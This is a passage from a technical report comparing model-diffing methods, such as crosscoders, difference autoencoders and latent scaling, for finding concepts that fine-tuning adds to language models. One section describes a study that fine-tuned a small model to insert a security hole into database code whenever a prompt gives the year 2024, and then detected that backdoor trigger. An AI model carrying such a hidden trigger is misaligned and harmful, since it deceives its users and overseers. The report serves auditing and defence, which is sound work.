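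$$\nu^{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{\|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the latent's two decoder vectors. A chat-only latent's base vector is at most 20 percent as long as its chat vector, so its error ratio can hardly exceed 0.2. In other words, a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder passes this half of the test almost automatically. That confirms that shrinkage has gone, but it is not independent evidence that the base model lacks the concept. The reconstruction ratio is the more demanding check because it also measures what the other latents contribute.

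By the same formula, a latent can have a low error ratio without being exclusive by norm if its base vector is fairly long but points in another direction. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 latents have both ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number that are chat-only by norm.

Many of the 134 chat-only latents are easy to interpret. One fires on personal questions, and its activation reaches 57 when a user asks Gemma "When were you scared?", but only 16 for "When are people scared?" Several others concern refusals. Adding the decoder vector of a latent for harmful requests to the chat model's activations makes the model balk at explaining how to make cheese. Adding the vector of a latent for stereotypes makes it warn about stereotypes. In both cases the model still eventually gives some information about cheese.

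Minder and colleagues also had a language model describe the latents and tested how well each description predicted where its latent fires. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored worst. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, latents scored about equally well whatever their ratios, so the less chat-specific ones are not simply noise.

### Do the chat-only latents change behaviour?

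A latent could pass all these tests and still have little to do with how the chat model behaves. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether chat-specific latents can make up the difference between the two models. They ran both models on the same text and took the base model's activation at layer 13. To this they added the chat-side contribution of a chosen set of latents $S$:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

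They then ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and those of the unaltered chat model. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A set of latents matters for chat behaviour if adding it to the base activation lowers the KL divergence.

The test covered 512 conversations, with responses written by the chat model. The team reported results for full responses and separately for the second through tenth tokens, where the KL divergence was more than three times as high. These tokens often determine whether the model answers or refuses.

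Replacing the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model with its reconstruction of the chat model, which uses every latent, reduced the KL divergence by 78 percent on the early tokens and 59 percent over full responses. The figures were almost identical for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. The two crosscoders therefore contain about the same amount of behavioural information, but they differ in how easily an auditor can find it.

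To test this, the team split each of the same two groups of 3,176 latents in half by $\Delta$. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the early-token KL divergence by 50 percent and the bottom half by 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When the team ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the half it selected did nearly as well on the early tokens as BatchTopK's top half. An auditor who already has an L1 crosscoder can thus get much of BatchTopK's benefit without retraining.

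The gap between 50 and 6 percent may exaggerate how well norms sort the BatchTopK latents. The formula adds a latent's whole chat vector to a base activation that may already contain part of the concept. A latent with a $\Delta$ of 0.8 has a base vector 40 percent as long as its chat vector, so if the two point the same way, the patched activation would contain the concept at 140 percent of its proper strength. If the experiment followed the published formula exactly, this overshoot would make the bottom half in particular look worse, because its latents have longer base vectors.

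About 40 percent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, using the chat model's real activations on these tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This matched or slightly beat the most chat-specific half of the latents. The latents do carry chat behaviour, but their success in the test may depend a lot on which tokens they fire on.

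### Other models and narrower fine-tunes

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison of ratios on four more pairs. Two were Llama 3 base models and their chat versions. In the other two, the starting model had already been fine-tuned. One of these pairs was Gemma 2 2B's chat version and a medical fine-tune of it, and the other was a small Qwen reasoning model before and after a long further run of reinforcement learning. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

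| Pair | L1: exclusive to the fine-tune by norm | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the fine-tune by norm | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

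The L1 crosscoder does badly on every pair, and worst on the narrow fine-tunes, where nearly all of its exclusive latents are false. BatchTopK does much better on both Llama pairs, though its error rate there is well above the rate for Gemma. Those Llama error rates reflect only 13 false latents in the larger model and two in the smaller.

For the last two pairs, the paper reports a false rate of 0.0 percent for BatchTopK, but only because the crosscoder labelled no latents as exclusive. Latent scaling also finds few, with 13 latents in the medical pair and none in the reasoning pair having both ratios below 0.2. Perhaps these fine-tunes introduced almost no new concepts and mostly changed how the model uses old ones. But a crosscoder that misses small differences would give the same result, so although BatchTopK avoided false exclusives in these two pairs, they don't show that it can find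 real ones.

BatchTopK crosscoders also take some care to train. For Llama 3.1 8B, the team had to start with shorter decoder vectors to get training to converge, and they gradually lowered $k$ from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps to prevent dead latents. All five comparisons used small models, and the team doesn't know how well the latents would work in larger models or at other layers.

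### What BatchTopK still misses

The largest gap is in the reconstruction error. In the patching test, Minder and colleagues also kept the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activation and added only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this leftover part reduced the KL divergence slightly more than patching in all the latents did. Dumas and colleagues put both reductions at about 60 percent. They can total more than 100 percent because the effects of two patches on a model's output don't add. On the early tokens, the leftover part performed less than half as well as the latents. So the crosscoder captures how a response begins, but an auditor who reads only its latents could miss much of what makes the rest of the response different.

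Crosscoder training is also biased towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 for each model, and a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 for the chat model but not for the base model. Training selects the shared latent because its total benefit is 1.2, even though the chat-only latent helps the chat model more. Dumas and colleagues note that an exclusive latent must therefore be unusually useful to enter the dictionary. This favours concepts that occur often, so the crosscoder can miss subtler or rarer differences.

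One way to remove the bias is to give each model its own budget of $k$ active latents and rank the latents separately for each model, using only that model's decoder norm. Minder and colleagues tried this and got more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased and the number of latents that passed the ratio tests did not rise.

With separate budgets, a shared latent uses one place in the chat model's budget and one in the base model's, the same as a chat-only latent and a base-only latent together. In the example with 100, 30 and 20 tokens, the informative and misleading solutions therefore both need 130 places for the chat model and 120 for the base model. The L1 penalty creates the same tie. The single budget causes both the bias towards shared latents and the protection against decoupling, so it is hard to remove the bias without losing the protection.

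Changing the scoring formula didn't produce more chat-specific latents either. The team concatenated the two decoder vectors and used the length of the result instead of the sum of their lengths. A shared latent with two vectors of length 0.6 then scores about 0.85 instead of 1.2, which ranks it below a one-sided latent with a vector of length 1. The lack of improvement suggests that the bias comes less from the ranking than from the fact that a shared latent helps reconstruct two models at once.

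Some differences between the models may also end up inside the shared latents. In the L1 crosscoder, 90 percent of shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61 percent did. Minder and colleagues did not explore the shared latents much, so the reason is unclear. Some of these latents could be combining a chat concept and a different base concept to use one latent instead of two, and an auditor who looks only at decoder norms would miss them.

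### Tied crosscoders

Other designs try to avoid these problems when the two models are closely related. A tied crosscoder, which Dumas and colleagues list among the alternatives, no longer forces both models to use a concept on the same tokens. It arranges latents in groups of three, with one activation shared by both models and one for each model alone, but only one pair of decoder vectors:

$$\hat h^A = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^A\right) d_i^A + c^A \qquad\qquad \hat h^B = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^B\right) d_i^B + c^B$$

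If the chat model uses a concept on 30 extra tokens, the group's chat latent can fire on those tokens, and the shared decoder vectors still show that the concept is not new. A plain L1 penalty would be the same for firing the two separate latents together as for firing the shared one, so training uses a weighted penalty that is lower for the shared latent.

In a tied crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one group of latents concerned refusals. Its chat latent fired when the assistant refused a request, and its base latent fired on refusals in ordinary web text. Another refusal group had a base latent for legal and medical disclaimers, which suggests that chat training brought together several kinds of refusal that the base model already had. No concept looked entirely new, because in every group whose chat latent fired at all, the shared latent fired on more tokens.

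These results trace a chat behaviour to its origin in the base model, which decoder norms can't do. But they come from reading examples for selected latents, without the ratio or patching tests that Minder and colleagues applied to BatchTopK. The weight that favours shared latents may also have hidden new concepts.

### Autoencoders trained on differences

Dumas and colleagues tried a simpler approach. They subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's on every token and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result:

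$$h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + c$$

Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so the dictionary doesn't use latents for it. This removes the bias towards shared latents because there are none to compete with.

On Gemma 2 2B, the difference autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88 percent of the KL gap between the base and chat models, and its leftover error closed 30 percent. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed about 60 percent. The latents that latent scaling rated most chat-specific, tested alone at two cut-offs, closed roughly 10 to 20 percent of the gap for the crosscoder and about 40 to 60 percent for the difference autoencoder.

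A smaller difference autoencoder, with only 2,304 latents in total, still closed 37 and 55 percent of the gap at the two cut-offs, and 82 percent with all its latents. The method's lead therefore doesn't seem to come from the full-size version having many more latents below these cut-offs. The difference autoencoder is clearly the better method for predicting how chat training changed Gemma's behaviour.

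Training on the difference between the two models' activations reveals less about exclusivity. A concept with strength 2.0 in the chat model and 0.6 in the base model produces the same difference, 1.4, as a concept with strength 1.4 that is absent from the base model. Each latent has only one decoder vector, so its norms can't be compared between models, and the team still needed latent scaling to judge which latents were specific to the chat model. Subtracting the activations also makes sense only if the same direction means the same thing in both models.

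*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports an even larger advantage. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database code with a security hole whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. He then scored how well the best single latent in each dictionary picked out prompts with this trigger. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01, on a scale where 1 is meant to be perfect.

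The scoring makes both figures hard to interpret. Kumar counted each latent as active on at most its top 5 percent of samples, or 125 out of 2,500, while 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could be active on only a quarter of those 500, which caps the score at 0.40. The difference autoencoder reached this cap, so it may be better than its score suggests. A latent that was active on a random 5 percent of samples would score about 0.08. The best of the 30,720 crosscoder latents scored below that, so something probably went wrong in training, which used only 250,000 tokens. The crosscoder also used an L1 penalty, so the experiment doesn't test BatchTopK.

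### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder*, which appeared in March 2026, combines the two approaches. It keeps a BatchTopK crosscoder's pairs of decoder vectors and adds a term to the loss for the difference between the models. It also sets aside 20 percent of the latents for what the models share and gives them a larger budget of active latents. The remaining latents have to account for the difference on their own:

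$$L_\Delta = \left\|\left(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_i\left(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2$$

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. A small, rare change adds little to the ordinary reconstruction error but makes up a larger share of this new term.

The training text also highlights the difference between the two models. The base model answers 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000. Both models then process all the answers, and the crosscoder trains on the resulting activations. This text makes up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The rest includes the fine-tuning data when it is available, though the method worked about as well without it in the two settings tested.

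The test used ten fine-tuned models with known, deliberately narrow changes. For example, one had learned the false claim that bakers recommend a 450°F oven for cakes, another had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and several gave reckless financial or medical advice. For each model, the team took the three non-shared latents whose decoder norms were most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. They then checked whether these latents fired on relevant text and whether steering with them (adding or subtracting their decoder vectors) changed the model's behaviour as expected.

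Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent for all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents (a subset forced to have the same decoder vector in both models) succeeded on six. A plain BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four, or five according to the paper's list of its successes. Fine-tuning had certainly changed these models, but BatchTopK still missed the change in about half of them. This helps to explain the empty rows for the medical and reasoning fine-tunes in the earlier table.

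A method designed to find differences might also report differences that don't exist. To check this, the team applied Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, meaning that each latent's decoder norms were almost equal for the two copies. None of the latents passed the behavioural checks.

The paper also claims a false positive rate of zero, but it defines a false positive as a fine-tuned model for which the method finds no working latent, which is a missed detection. The rate doesn't measure how often the base model also has the concept behind a latent, and the base model apparently does have it for some latents. Steering the base model with the latent for reckless advice made it give such advice, and *Delta-Crosscoder* concludes that the base model already had this capability but didn't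 normally use it. By this report's definition, calling that latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model would be a mistake.

The decoder norms don't support that label either. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative decoder norm of "52.5", which must be a percentage if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Then its shorter decoder vector was about 90 percent as long as the other, and every cut-off in use would class the latent as shared. The two vectors differed more in direction, with cosine similarities across the dictionary centred near 0.2. An auditor can therefore use Delta-Crosscoder to find the latent behind a change in behaviour, but still has to check whether the concept is new.

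## Why might the corrections fail when the two models are far apart?

A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, so a direction in activation space usually keeps roughly the same meaning in both. Latent scaling and several other checks for fine-tuned models depend on this correspondence, which separately pretrained models lack. BatchTopK doesn't need it, but its protection against false exclusives probably weakens the more the models differ. Hardly anyone has tested either point directly. The calculations below are inferences from the loss functions unless a source is named.

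### Checks that need shared coordinates

Latent scaling takes a latent's decoder vector for model A and finds the multiplier that best fits it to model B's activations. As Minder and colleagues show, the least-squares answer is

$$\beta^B = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\,\big(d^A \cdot h^B(x)\big)}{\|d^A\|^2 \sum_x f(x)^2}$$

The product $d^A \cdot h^B(x)$ pairs each number in A's decoder vector with the number in the same position in B's activation. This is meaningful only if each position plays the same role in both models, and there is no reason to expect this when the models start from different random weights.

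Suppose two such models represent a concept equally strongly and on exactly the same tokens, independently of everything else they represent. The multiplier is then 1 for model A, and for model B it is the cosine between the latent's two decoder vectors. Unrelated directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative, which is about 0.016 for 4,096-dimensional activations. A fully shared concept would therefore fall below the cut-offs of 0.2 for the error ratio and 0.5 for the reconstruction ratio. Almost any other latent would too, so a low ratio between unrelated models is not evidence that a latent is exclusive to one of them.

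If the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, the product is undefined, as it is for one of the pairs that Jiralerspong and Bricken studied. Padding the shorter vector with zeros would produce a meaningless number.

When the sizes match, a large share of negative multipliers is a warning sign. Random cosines are negative about half the time, so about half of model B's multipliers should be too. Minder and colleagues discarded latents with negative base-model multipliers, which removed at most 47 from the L1 crosscoder and none from the BatchTopK one. An auditor who had to discard half the latents should suspect that the two models' coordinates don't match.

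Other checks fail for the same reason. In the search for mirrored pairs, even perfect twins from unrelated models would have a cosine near zero, so finding none doesn't rule them out. The patching test would feed one model's activations into the later layers of the other, which were not trained on them. Difference autoencoders rely on subtraction to cancel what the models share, but if a shared concept has vectors of length 1 at right angles, their difference has length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which is larger than the concept's vector in either model. The extra loss term in *Delta-Crosscoder* has the same weakness.

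Comparing activations could partly replace the search for twins. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish similarity between decoder vectors from similarity between activations, which measures how far two latents fire on the same inputs with proportional strength. Measuring activation similarity requires only common text, so an auditor could use it to compare A-only and B-only latents in any crosscoder. However, the paper proves that neither kind of similarity constrains the other. Two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or always fire together and have unrelated decoder vectors. A search by activation could therefore pair two different concepts that occur together, and it would miss mirrored pairs like those in Gemma that fired mostly in different contexts.

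Shared coordinates also matter for a result from Chaudhari and colleagues, who trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model independently from scratch. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. However, separately trained models should produce a cosine near zero even for a concept they share, so this measurement can't show whether the crosscoder overestimated sharing.

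### Rotations leave the crosscoder loss unchanged

The crosscoder itself never compares coordinates between models. Imagine rotating all of model B's activations with a matrix $R$, which preserves lengths and angles, and rotating B's encoder vectors, decoder vectors and offset to match. Then

$$(R e^B)\cdot(R h^B) = e^B \cdot h^B \qquad \|R h^B - R \hat h^B\| = \|h^B - \hat h^B\| \qquad \|R d^B\| = \|d^B\|$$

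Rotating model B's activations, and the crosscoder's weights for B to match, leaves the latent activations, reconstruction error and decoder norms unchanged. Each solution therefore has a rotated counterpart with the same loss and the same relative norm differences $\Delta$. Placing B's activations in a larger space without changing their lengths has no effect either, so the argument also holds when the two models have different dimensions.

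The argument that BatchTopK discourages latent decoupling therefore still holds. A shared latent uses one place in the budget and two one-sided latents use two, whatever directions they point in. BatchTopK still has no penalty that shrinks the weaker vector. The L1 crosscoder's faults also apply to dissimilar models, so there is no reason to go back to using it.

Training might find shared latents later or less often when the two models are unrelated, even though equally good solutions exist. Minder and colleagues start each latent with the same vectors for both models. This is a good starting point when one model is a fine-tune of the other, because a shared concept has nearly the same direction in both. When the models are unrelated, a vector that happens to suit model A is arbitrary for model B.

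A simple control would be to pair a model with a rotated copy of itself. The two would share every concept, so any exclusive latents would be artefacts. The *Delta-Crosscoder* test on two identical copies of Llama can't replace this control, because those copies also had the same coordinates. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, already uses a broadly similar control. It warns that specific latents can appear even when the conditions have no systematic difference, so it trains a null crosscoder and requires the real one to find at least twice as many specific latents.

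### Stretching changes the norms

Separately trained models may differ by more than a rotation. Suppose that model B represents everything model A does, but its vectors are only one-fifth as long along some directions. A shared concept along one of those directions has a $\Delta$ of 0.9 and counts as exclusive to A. But B may use the concept just as much, because its later layers can scale it up by five. A shorter vector is some evidence of weaker use within one activation space, but it is much less reliable evidence when the vectors come from two different spaces.

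The rescaling that Jiralerspong and Bricken use corrects only the overall scale. They also exclude from the loss any activation more than twice the median length for its batch, because some of Qwen's were up to ten times the median, especially at the first token. This handles outlying tokens, but neither step corrects individual directions that one model stretches or compresses.

Their synthetic test doesn't cover this case either. To imitate a difference in architecture, it multiplies model B's concept vectors by a random matrix and adds a small random offset. With 256 dimensions and independent random entries, the matrix changes the relative lengths of the vectors by only about 4 percent, even though it isn't a rotation, so shared concepts keep nearly equal norms, which is the favourable case.

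One possible remedy is to whiten both sets of activations before training, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. If model B's activations are an invertible linear transformation of model A's, whitening reduces the difference to a rotation, and the norm scores no longer depend on the stretch. But whitening also enlarges directions with little variation, including ones that are mostly noise, and it would remove some real differences in how strongly each model represents a concept.

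### Less overlap weakens BatchTopK

BatchTopK favours a shared latent because it saves places in the budget, but the saving depends on how often both models use the concept on the same token. Among tokens on which at least one model uses the concept, let $p$ be the share on which both do. Two one-sided latents need $1+p$ places per token on average. Adding a third, shared latent reduces this to 1, which saves $p$ places per token but requires one extra dictionary entry whatever the value of $p$.

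In the earlier example, the models had 100 of 150 tokens in common, so $p$ was about 0.67. If $p$ halves as the models diverge, the concept has to appear on twice as many tokens before the saving justifies the dictionary entry. A limited dictionary size therefore matters more as overlap falls, and rare concepts should decouple first.

The crosscoder could instead represent the concept in both models with a single latent that has a vector for each model. If both models use the concept equally often and at the same strength, the best such latent leaves a share $(1-p)/(2(1+p))$ of the concept's squared strength unexplained.

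| Overlap $p$ | Places per token saved by a shared latent | Squared strength that a single latent leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 33% |

A single latent reconstructs a concept almost well enough when overlap is high, but badly when it is low. A separate shared latent also saves less as overlap falls, because it is useful in fewer places. At low overlap, two one-sided latents therefore become the best use of a crowded dictionary, and both are false exclusives. The synthetic test by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fits this account, since the concepts that their crosscoder wrongly represented as exclusive were rarely active in both models at once.

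Even complete overlap isn't enough if the models use a concept with different strengths. Suppose its strength is 3 in model A and 1 in model B on one token, and 1 in A and 3 in B on another. A crosscoder latent has one activation per token for both models, so it can't reproduce this pattern. Its best reconstruction is a strength of 2 in both models on both tokens, which leaves a squared error of 4 out of a total squared strength of 20, or 20 percent. This latent has a $\Delta$ of 0.5, so it looks shared. Two one-sided latents, one for each model, would remove the error but would be labeled model-exclusive. Differences in tokenization or in what the chosen layers compute can add to such mismatches. For instance, "1989" may be one token in one model but split into "198" and "9" in the other.

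The best evidence on how much unrelated models overlap comes from *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which trained one dictionary on four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. All four models must use the same set of latents on each token, but each model can have its own activation strengths. The shared dictionary explained an average of 79.9 percent of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1 percent for separate dictionaries. If these models used most of their concepts on different tokens, this restriction should have reduced the explained variance much more.

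That is encouraging for BatchTopK, but variance mostly reflects common or strong concepts, and an auditor is often looking for rare ones. Ognev and colleagues also tested a standard crosscoder on the same four models, and it explained only 57.4 percent of the variance. Some of the gap may come from the crosscoder's single activation per latent, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

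### Unequal reconstruction

The crosscoder explained 67.9 percent of the variance for Qwen3, 69.0 percent for Llama-3.2 and 69.3 percent for OLMo-2, but only 23.3 percent for Gemma-3, a gap that its average doesn't show. A dictionary trained on Gemma alone explained 86.8 percent, the highest figure of the four models, so Gemma's activations aren't unusually hard to reconstruct.

An imbalance like this can distort the norm scores. Suppose two models' activations have the same total variance, and the crosscoder explains 69.3 percent of it in the first model and 23.3 percent in the second. The same latents produce both reconstructions, so if their vectors overlap little, the second model's vectors will typically be about $\sqrt{23.3/69.3}$, or 58 percent, as long as the first model's. An ordinary shared latent then has a $\Delta$ of about 0.71, which would count as exclusive under the 0.7 cut-off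 that Chaudhari and colleagues used. Minder and colleagues, who call a latent shared only if its $\Delta$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, would class it as neither shared nor exclusive. It would reach their 0.9 cut-off for exclusive latents only if the second model's vector were about a third of its typical length. Fitting the cut-offs to each histogram would help with a uniform shift like this one, but not if the crosscoder misses some kinds of concept more than others.

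A crosscoder can miss much of the variance in a model's activations and still capture much of what the model uses to predict text. Ognev and colleagues also replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where 0 is the result of using the average activation and 1 is normal performance, Gemma scored 0.73 and the others between 0.92 and 0.94. So the crosscoder captured more of what Gemma uses for prediction than you would expect from the 23.3 percent figure, though clearly less than for the other models.

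Minder and colleagues' loss uses the length of each model's error rather than its square, which could make an imbalance between the models worse. Removing a concept of strength $s$ from a much larger error of length $e$ shortens that error by about $s^2/(2e)$. Removing the same concept therefore reduces the loss half as much in a model whose error is twice as large, so training favours the model that the crosscoder already reconstructs well. This hardly mattered for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, where the BatchTopK crosscoder explained 88.1 percent of the base model's variance and 87.0 percent of the chat model's. For Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken give a single headline figure of 81.7 percent, so the two models could differ. Reporting the figure for each model separately would be an easy improvement.

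### One concept in A, many in B

Model A might represent refusal along one direction while model B uses four unrelated directions for four kinds of refusal. A BatchTopK crosscoder can handle this well with four shared latents that all have the same vector for A but different vectors for B. It then needs only one active latent per refusal to reconstruct both models. With one A-only latent and four B-only latents, it would need five latents in total and two active per refusal.

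When the dictionary has too few latents to represent each kind of refusal separately, one latent has to cover them all, and its best vector for B is the average of B's directions. The average of $k$ unrelated, equally common directions of length 1 has length $1/\sqrt{k}$. With four kinds of refusal, B's vector is half as long as A's and $\Delta$ is 0.75. With 25 kinds, it is one-fifth as long and the latent is classified as exclusive to A at the 0.9 cut-off, even though B represents every kind of refusal that A does. A broad concept in one model can therefore be falsely classified as exclusive when the other model has only narrow versions of it.

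Matching latents by activation doesn't avoid this problem. Suvorikova and colleagues analyze the case where one latent corresponds to several others that divide its inputs between them. Its similarity to each of these latents is the square root of that latent's share of the total squared activation. If four latents have equal shares, each similarity is only 0.5, so a search for close matches would find none.

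Some concepts may have no fixed direction in model B. Suvorikova and colleagues cite earlier work showing that features can have multidimensional structure. For example, if model B represents instances of a concept at evenly spaced points around a circle centered on zero, their average is zero, and a latent that fires equally on all of them has a B vector of zero length. BatchTopK does not prevent this, because sharing the latent would not improve B's reconstruction. The latent is falsely exclusive in the sense that B does represent the concept, but the label is correct under Jiralerspong and Bricken's definition, which depends only on whether B has a direct linear counterpart.

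### Dictionaries vary even when the models do not

A latent's label also depends on the training run that produced it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer component of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their latents across seeds. Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect in several layers of three language models and with two datasets.

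A comparison between separately trained dictionaries would therefore find many "exclusive" latents even if both dictionaries came from the same model. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by training one dictionary for both models, but training with another seed could still produce a different dictionary. BatchTopK may make this worse. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than those with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per token, even at the same sparsity. They did not study crosscoders, so whether BatchTopK crosscoders are also less stable is an open question.

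The random seed could change whether a concept is labelled shared or exclusive, as well as which latent represents it. When one shared latent and two one-sided latents give clearly different losses, most runs should find the solution with the lower loss. As the overlap between the models falls, the difference in loss shrinks, and chance has more influence on which solution training finds. An auditor could train several crosscoders with different seeds and trust only the exclusive latents that recur. This would remove errors caused by initialization, but not errors that the loss favours, since those would tend to recur in every run.

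The choice of method matters at least as much. Ognev and colleagues measured how evenly each pair of models used a latent, after correcting for differences in scale. With their own method, SharedSAE, all four models used most latents about equally. With two earlier shared-dictionary methods, most latents were one-sided for at least one pair. The models were the same each time, so they can't explain the one-sidedness alone. The even split doesn't prove that the models share nearly all their concepts either, because the SharedSAE loss rewards latents that let one model's activations reconstruct another's. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their sharing results may come directly from the training loss.

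### Two ways to repair latent scaling

An obvious solution to the coordinate problem is to translate the decoder vector into model B's coordinates before testing it. An auditor would run both models on the same text, learn an affine map $h^B \approx W h^A + b$ and replace $d^A$ with $W d^A$ in the latent-scaling formula. Only $W$ should act on the decoder vector, because the offset $b$ is the same for every activation and doesn't belong to any one concept. The ratios would then be defined even for models with different dimensions.

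The result would be only as accurate as the map, which has to translate far more concepts than it has dimensions. As a hard case, suppose the two models arrange the same concepts randomly and independently of each other, and each has ten times as many concepts as dimensions. If the concepts occur independently and equally often, the best linear map translates A's vector for a concept into one whose cosine with B's vector is only about $\sqrt{1/10}$, or 0.32, and whose length is about 0.32 of what it should be. Latent scaling can still return a multiplier near 1, because the shorter length makes up for the poor alignment. But an auditor who first rescaled the translated vector to normal length would get a ratio of about 0.32, below the 0.5 cut-off, and wrongly conclude that B lacks the concept.

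Real models probably have more similar arrangements than that, but linear maps between them still seem to lose something. Ognev and colleagues found that their sparse dictionary translated activations more accurately than the best affine map for all twelve ordered pairs among their four models. The comparison somewhat favored the dictionary, because the method used the target model to help select the active latents and used the length of the target's code to set the scale.

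The other repair needs no map. Instead of fixing a direction in advance, the auditor finds whatever direction in model B best tracks the latent's activation:

$$u^B = \frac{\sum_x \big(f(x)-\bar f\,\big)\, h^B(x)}{\sum_x \big(f(x)-\bar f\,\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the latent's average activation, and subtracting it keeps B's average activation from counting as evidence. The auditor computes $u^A$ in the same way and compares the two lengths. Rotating either model's activation space doesn't affect the test, and the two spaces can have different dimensions.

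With a free direction, however, anything B represents that occurs alongside the concept can also lengthen $u^B$. For example, Qwen's latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party fires on text about Chinese politics. Llama surely represents China and politics on those tokens, so $u^B$ would be long even if Llama lacked the latent's specific concept. A long $u^B$ would therefore be weak evidence that B shares the concept, though a very short one would be good evidence that B has no linear trace of it. The original test has the opposite weakness, because between unrelated models even a shared concept gives a low ratio by default.

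Removing the other latents' contributions would reduce this problem, but in a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder the repaired error ratio is approximately $\|d^B\|/\|d^A\|$, which an auditor can read directly off the decoder norms. It therefore repeats the norm test, much as the original error ratio does for a fine-tune. The repaired ratio would be more useful for an L1 crosscoder, where the penalty has shortened the decoder vectors. Applying the free-direction test to B's reconstruction gives new information about decoupling because it picks up other latents that fire at the same time, but it doesn't show whether those latents represent the same concept or a related one.

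A freely fitted direction also fits noise. Suppose a concept contributes one-tenth of the length of a typical activation. If model B lacks the concept, averaging over $m$ independent tokens on which the latent fires still leaves a random vector about $10/\sqrt{m}$ times as long as the concept's vector in A. This spurious ratio is 0.1 with 10,000 such tokens but 1 with only 100, so a rare latent would look fully shared by chance. An auditor could avoid this by finding the direction on half the tokens and measuring the fit on the other half.

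No published study appears to have tested either form of latent scaling on dissimilar models. Jiralerspong and Bricken come closest to testing the first form. They pass decoder vectors through a learned affine map and use the results to steer the other model, but they don't test how well the translated vectors explain its activations.

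## Do designated shared latents help, including between mixture-of-experts and dense models?

Designated shared latents are dictionary latents reserved for what two models have in common. They make exclusive latents easier to interpret when one model is a fine-tune of the other, but there is little evidence that they make the labels more accurate. Their usual form is also poorly suited to separately trained models, because it forces each designated latent to have the same decoder vector in both models.

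### Exclusive latents that fire too often

The idea of designating some latents as shared came from a problem Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed when they compared a small base model, similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Latents that were exclusive by norm fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Some were easy to interpret, but many seemed to mix unrelated concepts, at least one of which the other model probably has too.

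To look for the cause, the team generated synthetic activations for two models by summing known concepts, some shared by both models and some exclusive to one. Crosscoders trained on this data reproduced the three-peaked histogram of decoder norms and the wide range of cosines between the two decoder vectors of shared latents. Rotating the shared concepts further apart lowered those cosines.

Whether exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones depended on dictionary size. With 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, the two kinds fired about equally often. With 500 shared concepts, 100 exclusive to each model and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often.

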